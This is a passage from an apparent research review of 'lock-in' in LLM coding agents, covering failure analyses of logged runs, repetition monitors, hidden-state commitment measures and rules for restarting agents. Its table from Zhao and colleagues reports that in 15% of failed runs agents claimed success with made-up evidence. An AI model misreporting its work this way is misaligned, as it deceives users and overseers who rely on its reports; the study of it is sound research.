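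However, people and agents often get stuck at different points. Luchins's participants could see their method fail, but most still found no other. The agents in *Experience Rot* mostly didn't look at the result, but when they did, they nearly always corrected the mistake, because the right method was in the documentation or easy to work out. In Ye's test, DeepSeek behaved more like Luchins's participants, since its tools visibly failed on every turn and it never tried a different group of tools.

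Xu and colleagues mention the Einstellung effect but state that they don't claim a shared mechanism. They measured what agents searched for, wrote and read back, and acknowledge that they haven't established why agents stop checking. Their agents also followed a standing instruction nearly every time on the first task and almost never on the second, which few people would do.

Kaplan's participants relied less on the old water-jar formula after an unrelated word test, presumably because it had become less prominent in their minds. An agent's earlier call doesn't fade this way while it remains in the context, so an unrelated task might not weaken the agent's habit. Starting a new session removes the call, but the agent can pick up the outdated method again from its notes. If the habit came from training, it will still be there in a new session.

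## How lock-in appears in recorded agent runs

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately created difficulties for agents, with a planted suggestion, a rigged search or a tool that changed. These experiments show that agents can get stuck, but not how often this makes them fail at ordinary work. To find out, researchers have examined logs from thousands of long runs, mostly in programming, where tests show whether the agent succeeded.

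### When failed runs go wrong

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied agents that work through the command line. They combined seven models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Devstral 2) with three harnesses and collected 1,794 complete runs on 89 tasks; 1,184 of the runs failed. For each failed run, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels, then two people read the whole log and decided on the final ones. The labels marked the decisive error that led to the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

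The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, passed the point of no return by about step 12 and shown a visible sign by about step 16. The median gap between the error and the point of no return was only one step, though 239 runs had more than ten steps to recover.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and found out only at step 23, when the version-control program git reported that the folder wasn't a project. Printing the current folder would have exposed the error, but the agent had no particular reason to do so.

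Zhao and colleagues use "lock-in" in a different sense, to mean the point of no return. Every failed run has such a point by definition, even if the agent never knew how to do the task. An early point of no return therefore doesn't show that an agent became less willing to change its approach.

The causes of the decisive errors are more informative. The most common, at 31%, was an assumption that the agent hadn't checked. Another 15% came from ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement, and 33% from a lack of knowledge or ability. In only 4% did the decisive error consist of carrying on despite evidence against an assumption. So lock-in seldom starts the trouble, but it may still keep an agent from recovering. This table shows what agents mostly did after the point of no return:

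| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of all remaining steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

The failures in the first two rows are the closest to lock-in. They account for 39% of failed runs and 68% of the steps agents took after the point of no return. The clinic's agent would be in the first row, since it detects that something is wrong and keeps fixing the cache. But an agent that lacked the knowledge to do better could be in either row, so not all of these runs were locked in.

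In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to set up a shared folder and tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with an administrator's rights. The computer couldn't find sudo. Gemini concluded, without checking, that it lacked permission. It tried sudo three more times and finally built the folder inside its own home directory, which wasn't what the task asked for. That home directory was the administrator's, so the agent apparently had full rights from the start.

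### Whether the agents had evidence

About three-quarters of both successful and failed runs contained a visible error signal. The agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in only 37% of the failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on a signal than on whether one appears.

Part of this gap comes from the counting method. In failed runs, the first visible sign typically came after the point of no return, so many of those agents had nothing to respond to in time. An agent that responded well would probably have succeeded, and so would have been counted among the successful runs.

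Knowing the outcome also affects which errors look decisive. Agents made and corrected at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. If one of those runs had later failed for some other reason, a reader might have blamed the early error.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates more directly how often agents overlook evidence. It examines 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all the failures. The share of avoidable failures may be lower, because someone who knows the answer can recognise evidence that looked unremarkable at the time.

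The same paper shows that a label can be badly wrong about why a run failed. In one group of these public logs, 45% of the failures ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the run. The harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written, so an agent's reasoning can't explain that answer.

### Hard tasks and long runs

A long series of failed attempts may be due to lock-in or just to a hard task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* separates these two causes better than most studies because its 19 agents, built from 14 models and 8 harnesses, all worked on the same 500 software bugs. This gave Mehtiyev and Assunção 9,374 runs to compare.

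For every agent, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the same bug, the agents that succeeded usually took more steps than those that failed. Across the 416 bugs that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Both results can hold because hard bugs take more steps and agents fail on them more often. A rule that stopped every long run would therefore also stop some runs that would have solved hard bugs.

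The way agents began their runs fits the idea of early commitment better. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more bugs (rank correlation 0.68), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). But these correlations are based on only 19 agents, and the quickest to edit included old models such as Claude 3 Opus. Better models may read more before editing and solve more bugs for other reasons. Each agent also kept much the same habits on small and large bugs, so early editing seems to be a trait of the agent rather than a response to the bug.

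Each agent tried each bug only once, so the study can't show whether a fresh attempt would have gone better. Two of the agents offer a partial substitute, since both used Claude Opus 4.5 but in different harnesses. They solved 79% and 78% of the bugs and had the same outcome on 93% of them. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 67%:

0.79 × 0.78 + 0.21 × 0.22 ≈ 0.66 (0.67 with unrounded rates)

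More than four-fifths of each agent's failures were on bugs that the other also failed to fix. Most of these failures therefore probably had causes that would recur in other runs. Either the model couldn't fix the bug, or it tended to start with the same wrong idea each time. The second explanation is plausible for some of the 12 short fixes that no agent found. The best agents located the right file in all 12, but in 10 they misjudged which part of the program to change or how far the change should go.

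### Switching too little and too much

Logs of people doing the same work give some idea of how much switching between approaches is normal. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. In seven competitions, it compares 430 human records with 11 runs by Codex and 13 searches by MLEvolve, which develops several candidate solutions in separate branches. Both systems used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and had twelve hours per competition.

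Yan and colleagues counted a change of direction whenever an edit changed the underlying model, the representation of the data, the training goal or the validation method. People changed direction in 25% of their edits, Codex in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%. They then scored each of the three steps after a change as +1 if the result improved and −1 if it got worse. People averaged +0.089, while MLEvolve averaged −0.008, so its gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

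Codex spent much of its time on small adjustments. Competitors often combine the predictions of several models, and 78% of Codex's edits to such combinations only changed how much weight each model had. The best human competitors more often added a new model. Codex's routine resembles lock-in, but a solution that could be better isn't necessarily wrong, and Codex had no indication that it should abandon its solution.

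The top human competitors also went back to approaches they had set aside. They did this in 9% of the versions where it was possible, and 78% of these returns led to a better result than the version they had gone back to. Codex returned once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did. The figure for MLEvolve may be misleading because Yan and colleagues treated each path through its branches as a separate history. They probably would not have counted it as a return if MLEvolve started a new branch from an earlier solution.

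The human figures are only a rough standard, because people worked for weeks and the records contain only the versions they saved and made public. Codex adjusted weights about a fifth as often when it received a planning prompt based on human practice every 30 minutes, and its scores improved in five of the seven competitions. The other two changes were within the noise. Repeating a message without the planning advice didn't help, so the content of the advice mattered.

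Much stronger models also seem to settle quickly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. This isn't necessarily lock-in, since an agent that stops after one attempt may never see evidence that its approach is wrong. But it does make a wrong first idea likely to end up in the finished work.

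### Correct fixes that agents overwrite

Agents can also abandon a correct approach. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang et al., 2026) analysed 16,758 runs by GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and five Qwen3 models in three harnesses. It used TRAJEVAL, a method that compares the files and functions an agent reads and edits with those in the accepted fix.

On the 500 bugs that Mehtiyev and Assunção also used, the five stronger models usually found the right place in the code. In two of the harnesses, these models edited the right functions but produced a wrong patch in 60% to 69% of their failed runs. Kim and colleagues classified 914 failures of this kind from all seven models in one harness. In 266 of them (29%), the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final patch. In another 97 (11%), the agent wrote something close to the accepted fix and later overwrote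 or damaged it.

"Close" meant sharing more than half of the accepted fix's tokens, which doesn't make a patch correct. A stricter comparison of the 97 patches found 5 identical to the accepted fix, 25 nearly identical, 66 partly matching and 1 different. When the researchers submitted the five identical patches to the benchmark, all five passed.

Agents in that harness therefore rarely lost a demonstrably correct fix. It happened in 5 of about 1,600 failed runs, or about 2% if all the nearly identical patches are included. The real number could be higher, because an agent may also overwrite a correct fix that looks nothing like the accepted one.

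Kim and colleagues suggest saving a patch once it passes the existing tests, so that later edits can't destroy it. In their five cases, agents had written patches worth saving, but the researchers identified those patches by comparing them with the accepted fix. An agent doesn't have that fix, so it would need tests good enough to distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones.

Agents spoiled a nearly correct patch in about the same share of failures in short and long runs, so this mistake doesn't depend on a long history. Repeated editing that left no lasting change, however, became more common in longer runs.

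This is the main reason more switching isn't always better. An instruction to change approach after every failed test would get the clinic's agent away from the cache, but it would also make an agent with a nearly correct patch more likely to drop it because of one remaining error.

### Detecting repetition

A harness could try to detect lock-in while the agent is still working, and repetition is the easiest sign to check for. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) built a monitor called ToolPulse and tested it on 90 bugs in Python, C++ and Java, with agents using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Qwen3.6-27B.

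One of its alarms went off when an agent made the same tool call three times in a row. This happened in only 34 of 1,080 monitored runs. Another looked for what the researchers call "strategic fixation", which doesn't require identical calls. It describes every step by the tool and its arguments, the length of the agent's reasoning, the length of the result, the time taken and whether there was an error. It then divides the latest steps into three consecutive stretches, W₁, W₂ and W₃, and goes off if all three are similar:

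d(W₁, W₂) < θ, d(W₂, W₃) < θ and d(W₁, W₃) < θ

Here d is the distance between two stretches and θ is a fixed threshold. This alarm went off in 570 of the 1,080 runs. An alarm doesn't prove that an agent was locked in, because similar steps can be useful. For example, an agent that reads six related files in a row may look much like one that is stuck. Kimi K3, a model that reviewed the alarms in context, classified only 62% of them as justified.

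The monitor responded to each alarm with a reminder or advice. Agents made a substantive change after 62% of the justified alarms for strategic fixation, though some would probably have changed course anyway. But they fixed hardly any more bugs than agents without the monitor, which succeeded in 101 of 270 runs. Agents with the monitor succeeded in 99 to 105, depending on which of the four kinds of message it sent.

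The alarm rate also poorly predicted which model would fix more bugs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro set off the alarm nearly twice as often per step as Qwen3.6-27B, yet without help it fixed slightly more bugs (38 of 90, compared with 35). Something other than repetitive work may often prevent a repair, or the agents may have switched to approaches that were no better.

### Detecting a narrower range of actions

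Entropy measures how varied an agent's actions are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of recent actions that belong to type i. An agent that divides its actions equally among searching, reading, editing and testing has an entropy of 2 bits. If it then only edits and tests, in equal shares, its entropy falls to 1 bit. A fall like this could mean that the agent has stopped looking for other explanations.

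An agent with the right diagnosis also stops searching and starts editing and testing, so this pattern alone doesn't show lock-in. Whether an agent looks locked in depends partly on how its actions are grouped. In *TraceML*, Codex's mix of broad edit types differed from that of the top competitors about as much as different groups of people differed from each other. Its narrow routine showed up only when Yan and colleagues used much finer categories.

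The entropy of the clinic agent's diagnoses would be more useful than the entropy of its actions. Four fixes that all assume a cache is at fault have a diagnostic entropy of zero, however different their code is. But a program can't read a diagnosis from the name of a tool, so another model would have to judge which fixes assume the same diagnosis, and it could make mistakes.

### Looking inside the model

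Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Mehta and Datta's measure of how similar these states are across runs, which they call "representational commitment", is an average:

S = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of run i at the end of a given step. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. Mehta and Datta found a moderate link between similar states and consistent behaviour, judged by the length of the runs, in Llama-3.1-70B (r = −0.35). They also found the link in Qwen-2.5-72B and Phi-3-Medium-14B.

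Much of this link arises because runs that have read the same documents tend to have similar states and behave similarly. When the researchers accounted for the full text each run had read, the link almost disappeared. It was also absent on the hard questions, where a warning would be most useful.

The measure can show that an agent has settled on an answer but not whether the answer is right, because settled right and wrong answers have overlapping scores. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its behaviour 28% less variable than adding neutral text of the same length did, with no clear change in accuracy.

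The measure also needs several runs of the same task, so it can't detect one agent changing its mind. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) looks for signs of commitment within a single decision. One pattern of hidden states appeared in 14.0% of the sentences where an agent committed to an action and in 5.9% of other sentences at similar positions. After the commitment, patterns associated with reading the environment became rarer. A monitor might use such changes to detect when an agent stops gathering information, but agents with correct plans stop too.

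### Having another model watch the run

A second model can read the log as the agent works. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs, half of which later failed, and asking whether each had already passed the point of no return. When Claude flagged a run as past that point, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18% of the runs that were past it when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. It flagged at most 9% of failures before the point of no return.

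The requirements helped most with errors that look normal in the log. When an agent had ignored a requirement, Claude caught the error in 3% of cases without the requirements and 22% with them. A monitor that hadn't seen the bug report would have the same problem with the clinic's agent, because a series of cache fixes looks orderly on its own.

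## When an agent should restart

Even if a monitor correctly predicts that a run will fail, stopping the run may not help. A restart gives up whatever chance the current run still has, and the new attempt has to work with what remains of the budget. An agent should therefore restart when a fresh attempt with the remaining budget is likelier to succeed than the current run:

R(B − t) > V(t)

B is the total budget in steps, and t is the number of steps the agent has used. V(t) is the chance that the current run succeeds if it continues, and R(B − t) is the chance that a clean restart succeeds in the remaining steps.

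Suppose the clinic's agent is limited to 100 steps and has used 40 on the cache. If it continues, it has a 10% chance of finding the time-zone error. A fresh run has a 30% chance of finding it in the remaining 60 steps, so the agent should restart. If it had already used 85 steps, it should continue despite its poor chances, because fresh runs almost never finish within 15.

### Measuring the chance of success during a run

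V(t) is the chance that an agent will succeed, given the part of the run completed so far. It can't be measured from a single run, which has only one outcome. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) call V(t) the prefix value and estimated it by resuming an agent many times from the same point, as described in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*.

Their main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning mode off, in a simple harness with a limit of 100 steps. It made eight attempts at each of 150 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. It solved 77 of them every time and never solved 28. The researchers took failed runs from the 21 bugs that the agent had solved two to six times, because a failed run on those bugs could plausibly have succeeded.

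For each failed run, the researchers repeated the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and saved its state at regular intervals. They dropped about a quarter of the runs they tried to reproduce because some output differed from the original. A resumed agent received the same files and conversation, along with the steps that remained. They started with eight continuations from each saved point and added more where the chance of success seemed to fall. The final data included 47 failed runs and 15,576 continuations.

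In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in matplotlib. Of 32 continuations started after step 5, 9 succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided that a different part of the code was responsible and searched for it. None of the 32 continuations started after that step succeeded. The search changed nothing, so the loss must have come from the agent's new diagnosis. The clinic's agent may be in a similar position once it has opened the calendar page and blamed the cache.

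Shen and colleagues call a loss in an agent's chance of success a "cliff" if a single step accounts for at least half of it, and "erosion" if it is more gradual. They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. In one erosion, on a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the agent's chance of success fell from about 75% at step 5 to nearly zero at step 28, while it pursued one idea about where some invalid numbers came from.

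Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the earliest step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested. They measured how often the same agent could still succeed, whereas Zhao and colleagues judged this point from logs. In Shen and colleagues' tests, it came a median of six steps after the largest drop in the agent's chance of success.

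The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit, which fits the idea that agents commit to a diagnosis while still reading the code.

A falling prefix value doesn't always mean lock-in, though. Continuations that start later have fewer steps left, and 31% of all continuations ran out of steps. When the researchers gave the agent the full 100 steps from every saved point in ten of the runs, the largest drop moved later in four of them, so some of the fall in value came from having fewer steps left.

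### What restarting gained

Shen and colleagues used the eight original runs on each bug to estimate the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed within a given number of steps. They defined the restart point as the first step at which this chance exceeded the prefix value by at least 10 percentage points. They then calculated how several restart rules would have performed.

For comparison, four AI judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) read the logs and marked the first mistake. The table gives the expected success rate on the failed runs alone and on a random run on the same bugs, which may succeed or fail.

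| When the agent restarts | Failed runs | Random run |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 44% |
| At the measured restart point | 29% | 57% |
| At the largest drop | 26% | 56% |
| At the point of no return | 20% | 53% |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's first mistake | 32% | 40% |
| At GPT-6 Astra's first mistake | 32% | 37% |
| At GPT-5.5's first mistake | 16% | 36% |
| At o3's first mistake | 12% | 41% |
| Always after step 10 | 37% | 37% |

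Restarting at the measured point raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting where a GPT-6 judge saw the first mistake lowered it. The two columns show that the drop came from the successful runs. The judges found mistakes in 8 of 10 of them, and restarting those runs would have thrown away successes. On failed runs, the judges' labels did slightly better than the measured restart point.

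The calculation included the losses from judges restarting runs that were going to succeed, but assumed that a controller using measured values would never make this error. Much of the gain to 57% depends on this assumption. A real controller could make errors too, and generating hundreds of continuations for every run would be impractical.

The judges' labels were still poor guides to where the agent's chance of success fell. It didn't fall at 64 of the 95 marked steps that the researchers tested. A human reader did little better, since the chance didn't fall at 5 of the 10 marked steps tested. This is a reason for caution about any study that identifies when an agent went wrong by reading its logs.

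The researchers also ran actual restarts, eight for each of the 30 failed runs that had a restart point. These 240 attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% for restarting and an estimated 26% for continuing.

The average combines two groups of runs with very different results. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same thing, so any measured difference is noise. Fresh attempts in these runs succeeded 26% of the time, against an estimated 27% for continuing. In the other 17 runs, fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time, against 25% for continuing. In one of these, the agent had to fix a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The estimated chance of success from continuing at step 19 was zero, but seven of eight fresh attempts succeeded.

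The true difference for the 17 runs may be smaller than 24 points. The restart rule selects steps where the estimate for continuing is low, so it tends to include some estimates that are too low by chance. The fresh attempts tested only the estimate for restarting, not the one for continuing.

Restarting helped a weaker agent less, because a fresh attempt would probably fail too. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in only 34% of its original runs, and restarting at the measured point raised its expected success on the affected bugs by 5 points.

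### Whether a failed attempt spoils the next one

Shen and colleagues' restarts began with no record of the failed run. Many agents retry with the failed attempt still in the context, and Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposed a model of how much this harms them. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. After a failure, the context is contaminated, and each later attempt succeeds with a lower probability, p₁. The agent fails overall only if the first attempt and all K − 1 later ones fail, so its chance of success within K attempts is:

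P(K) = p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Yang applied the formula to the coding agent Verdent, which solved 76.1% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If all attempts were independent and had a 76.1% chance of success, three would solve 98.6%:

1 − 0.239³ ≈ 0.986

With p₀ = 0.761 and p₁ = 0.113, Yang's formula gives the observed figure:

0.761 + 0.239 × (1 − 0.887²) ≈ 0.812

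On this account, a failed attempt cuts the agent's chance of solving the bug on the next attempt from 76% to 11%. Clearing the context before each retry would restore the chance to 76%, and the agent would then solve 21% more bugs in three attempts.

The close fit is not evidence for the model, because Yang calculated p₁ from the 81.2% that the model is supposed to explain. With a different p₁, the formula could have fitted any success rate from 76.1% to 100%.

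Differences in difficulty explain the same figures without any contamination, just as a mixture of easy and hopeless tasks can look like lock-in. Suppose the agent always solves 69.3% of the bugs, solves 13.6% half the time and never solves the other 17.1%. Each attempt is fresh and has the same chance as the one before:

- One attempt solves 0.693 + 0.136 × 0.5 = 0.761.
- Three attempts solve 0.693 + 0.136 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.812.

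In this example, the agent can't fix most of the bugs that remain after the first attempt, so only 14% of second attempts succeed. Even the overall success rate after two attempts would barely distinguish the explanations, since Yang's model predicts 78.8% and this mixture predicts 79.5%.

Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* doesn't show contamination either. The company allowed the agent "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and counted a bug as solved if any attempt succeeded. The report doesn't state whether the agent could see its earlier failures.

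Fresh retries also succeed less often than independent attempts would. Yang reports that the coding agent USEagent solved 33.2% of bugs at the first attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts, where independence would predict 86.7%. Another coding agent, OpenHands, solved 26.8% and 44.1%, where independence would predict 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to some bugs being harder than others and treats them as a separate phenomenon, but differences in difficulty would also explain the Verdent result. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gave coding agents chains of twenty requests, models completed 39% to 67% of chains per attempt and only 60% to 84% within eight attempts.

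We can test Yang's formula directly on the original runs in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. Their agent solved 68% of bugs per attempt, and the results of its eight separate runs imply that three attempts would solve about 76%. With these figures, the formula gives a p₁ of about 0.13, which would mean severe contamination, but there was none because every run started fresh.

Contamination may still be real. Adnan and Kuhn found signs of it in weaker models by clearing the conversation and changing nothing else. Verdent's two success rates don't allow that comparison, but they show why an agent deciding whether to restart shouldn't use its average success rate as R. A run that is going badly is more likely to involve a hard bug, which a fresh attempt will often fail to fix too.

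### How much an alarm is worth

A harness can't resume every run hundreds of times to measure V(t), but it can use a monitor that raises an alarm when a run looks likely to fail. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, worked out how much the success rate changes if each alarm triggers a clean restart:

Gain = (1 − p) × TPR × R − p × FPR × (1 − R)

- p is the chance that the current run succeeds if it continues.
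- R is the chance that a clean restart succeeds with the remaining budget.
- TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of runs heading for failure that the alarm stops.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of runs heading for success that the alarm stops.

(Jain and Vedam use q for what is p here, and p for what is R here.) The first term counts the runs stopped by the alarm that would have failed, but where the restart succeeds. The second counts the stopped runs that would have succeeded, but where the restart fails.

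Suppose half of all runs would succeed, and the alarm correctly classifies 90% of both successful and failing runs. Then p = 0.5, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, and the gain simplifies to 0.5R − 0.05. If fresh attempts never succeed (R = 0), the alarm lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points. If they succeed 80% of the time, the same alarm raises it by 35 points. In general, restarting after an alarm raises the success rate only when R is higher than the share of alarms that are false, which is 10% in this example.

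The formula applies to one task at a time. It assumes that the alarm uses no resources and that the result of a fresh attempt doesn't depend on whether the alarm went off. These assumptions are reasonable for repeated runs on one bug. But in a mix of bugs, the alarm may go off mainly on the hard ones, where restarts are least likely to work.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows that a monitor's accuracy can easily come from recognising hard problems. The tests measured how often a predictor ranked a random successful attempt above a random failed one, so chance is 50%. On 192,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty, made without looking at the attempt being ranked, scored 87%. Bulut also rebuilt a published method that predicts success from a model's internal states after four tokens. It scored 85% across all problems but 49.6% when it compared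 attempts at the same problem. Such a predictor could score well overall and still be no use for deciding whether an agent should restart a particular attempt.

### Restarting after a fixed number of steps

The simplest rule is to restart any unfinished run after a fixed number of steps, which requires no monitor. Jain and Vedam tested this using records of an agent's runs on seven SymPy bugs, with five runs per bug. They calculated what would have happened if the agent had restarted after 16 of its 30 model calls, leaving 14 for the second attempt.

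| Model | One attempt of 30 calls | Restart after call 16 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 85.1% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.6% | 26.3% | −42.3 |

The same restart rule, used with the same bugs and harness, led to very different results for Luna and DeepSeek. Luna's successful runs usually finished early. DeepSeek worked more slowly, so the rule stopped many good runs and then gave the new attempt too few calls.

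Luna's gain came from a single failed run. On one bug, four of its five runs had succeeded within nine calls and the fifth was still going at call 16. Replacing that run with an attempt that had a four-in-five chance of success accounts for the whole 2.3 points. When Jain and Vedam added 12 more bugs, the overall change for Luna was −0.2 points. They also compared restarting with continuing for each bug and model at six different times. A run was still in progress in 103 of these comparisons, and none of the 103 gave strong enough evidence, by their strict standard, to show which was better, which is unsurprising with only five runs per bug.

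If nobody knows how long a successful run takes, a harness can vary the length of its attempts. A Luby schedule uses many short attempts and a few long ones, with relative lengths such as 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) used one in a search where Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly proposed and improved rules for a control problem. With attempts of 5 to 40 rounds and 160 rounds in total, the schedule did nearly as well as the best mix of attempt lengths. That mix was known only in hindsight, and finding it had taken 4.6 times as many rounds.

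The schedule still needs a sensible basic unit. In the control problem, a unit of one round made the search take 2.8 times as long as the optimum. For DeepSeek on the SymPy bugs, every Luby schedule that Jain and Vedam tried had a success rate of zero, because none included an attempt long enough for the model to finish.

### Using the old edits

A restart discards useful work as well as mistakes. Bulut compared continuing with restarting on mathematics problems, using two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The model either continued its own partial solution or started again with as many tokens as the partial solution and its continuation had used together. In all nine cases where the token totals matched exactly, continuing did better, by a median of 31 percentage points.

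These nine cases all came from Ministral, and Bulut had selected partial solutions from which the model already succeeded most of the time. They show that restarting a run that is going well loses a lot, but not whether to restart one that is stuck on a wrong idea. A harness can't reliably distinguish the two, so it will restart some good runs.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reduced the work lost in a restart by letting the new attempt use the old edits. Their monitor, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same bug, which should make it rely less on the bug's difficulty alone. When the monitor raises an alarm, a new agent starts with the original files and no record of the old conversation. It also gets a command to view, apply or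 remove the old edits. The agent is told that the edits may be wrong and that it should reproduce the bug before trying them.

The new agent can look at some of the earlier attempt if it decides to, so this isn't a clean restart. But it doesn't read the old argument for the edits. Wang and colleagues found that written summaries of the failed attempt tended to lead the new agent back into the same faulty reasoning.

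Both kinds of restart were tested with Qwen3.6-27B on 500 runs covering 100 bugs. Without restarts, the agent succeeded in 66.6% of runs. The alarm was set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. It stopped 114 runs that would have failed and 80 that would have succeeded.

| Type of restart | Failing runs rescued (of 114) | Successful runs lost (of 80) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
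| Clean restart | 23 | 22 | 66.8% |
| Old edits available | 33 | 7 | 71.8% |

Clean restarts rescued and spoiled almost the same number of runs. They worked on 58 of the 80 runs that had succeeded without one (73%) but on only 23 of the 114 that had failed (20%), as one would expect if many of the failures involved hard bugs. When the restarted agent could see the old edits, it rescued ten more failing runs and lost 15 fewer successful ones, so most of the improvement came from making unnecessary restarts less harmful. The second agent could check and keep a correct fix that the first had nearly finished.

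The advantage over clean restarts was statistically clear for this model. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-31B also did better with the old edits than with clean restarts, by 2.2 and 1.6 points at the same alarm setting, but those differences could be due to chance.

The gains also required extra computation. Each new attempt received a fresh budget instead of what remained of the old one, so the experiment doesn't test the rule of restarting within a fixed total. For Qwen3.6-27B, restarts with old edits used 44% more tokens than single runs, compared with 18% for clean restarts. Part of the difference arose because the old agent had to keep working after the alarm until it finished its current edits. Stopping it immediately saved that work but left incomplete edits, and the share of successful runs lost rose from 9% to 19%.

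### Testing a restart rule before using it

A restart rule, like self-review, can help an agent that often fails and harm one that usually succeeds. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives the failure rate above which an intervention helps:

p* = d / (r + d)

Here r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successful runs that it spoils, including runs in which no alarm goes off. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 167 runs failed and 333 succeeded without restarts. Clean restarts rescued 14% of the failing runs and spoiled 7% of the successful ones, which puts the threshold at a failure rate of about 32%. The agent's failure rate was 33%, so it gained almost nothing from clean restarts. With the old edits available, the intervention rescued 20% and spoiled 2%, which lowers the threshold to about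 10%.

If those shares stayed the same, clean restarts would harm an agent that failed on a fifth of its tasks, while restarts that kept the old edits would still help it. The shares would probably differ somewhat for another agent, so the paper recommends first running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. If the intervention spoils a larger share of successful runs than the share of failing runs it rescues, running several attempts in parallel and choosing among them is usually safer than interrupting one.

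A pilot of that size can reveal a large loss, like DeepSeek's with the 16-call limit, but it can't reliably detect a gain of a few points. On 100 tasks, the 5.2-point improvement that Wang and colleagues measured would be about five more successes, and repeated runs of the same agent can easily differ by that much.

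## What to clear and what to keep at a reset

A clean restart removes the conversation, the agent's changes to the files and any record of what failed. A harness can also remove these separately, as Wang and colleagues did when they cleared the conversation but left the old edits available. Each of the three can help the next attempt or harm it. In the clinic's case, they might contain the following:

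| | Worth keeping | Better removed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user's later instructions, facts from files the agent has read | The argument for the cache theory, failed commands that the model may copy |
| Changed files | A new test that reproduces the bug | Four layers of cache code |
| Record of failures | What the failed tests showed | The agent's explanation of why they failed |

A context reset clears the conversation and keeps the files. After a reset, the clinic's agent would no longer read its own argument for the cache theory, but it would find all the cache code as soon as it opened the calendar page.

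### Describing or deleting a failed call

Gumaan tested several ways of changing what a model reads after a failed tool call. In one, the harness replaced the call with a short description based on the type of error, such as a note that the first attempt to create an event failed because of a badly formatted argument. This cut the average increase in repetition across the six small models by 76%, from 17.4 nats to about 4.1.

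On two of the models, a note that only reported a failed first attempt reduced repetition at least as well as the note with an explanation. A model may still need the explanation to write a better call, and sometimes it needs to see exactly what it wrote to find the mistake.

Telling the models not to repeat a failed call barely changed the probability that they would repeat it. Error messages that quoted the failed call raised the log-probability of repetition by another 0.7 nats.

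Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks in the simulated office, with up to six steps for each.

| What the harness did after a failure | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 10 |
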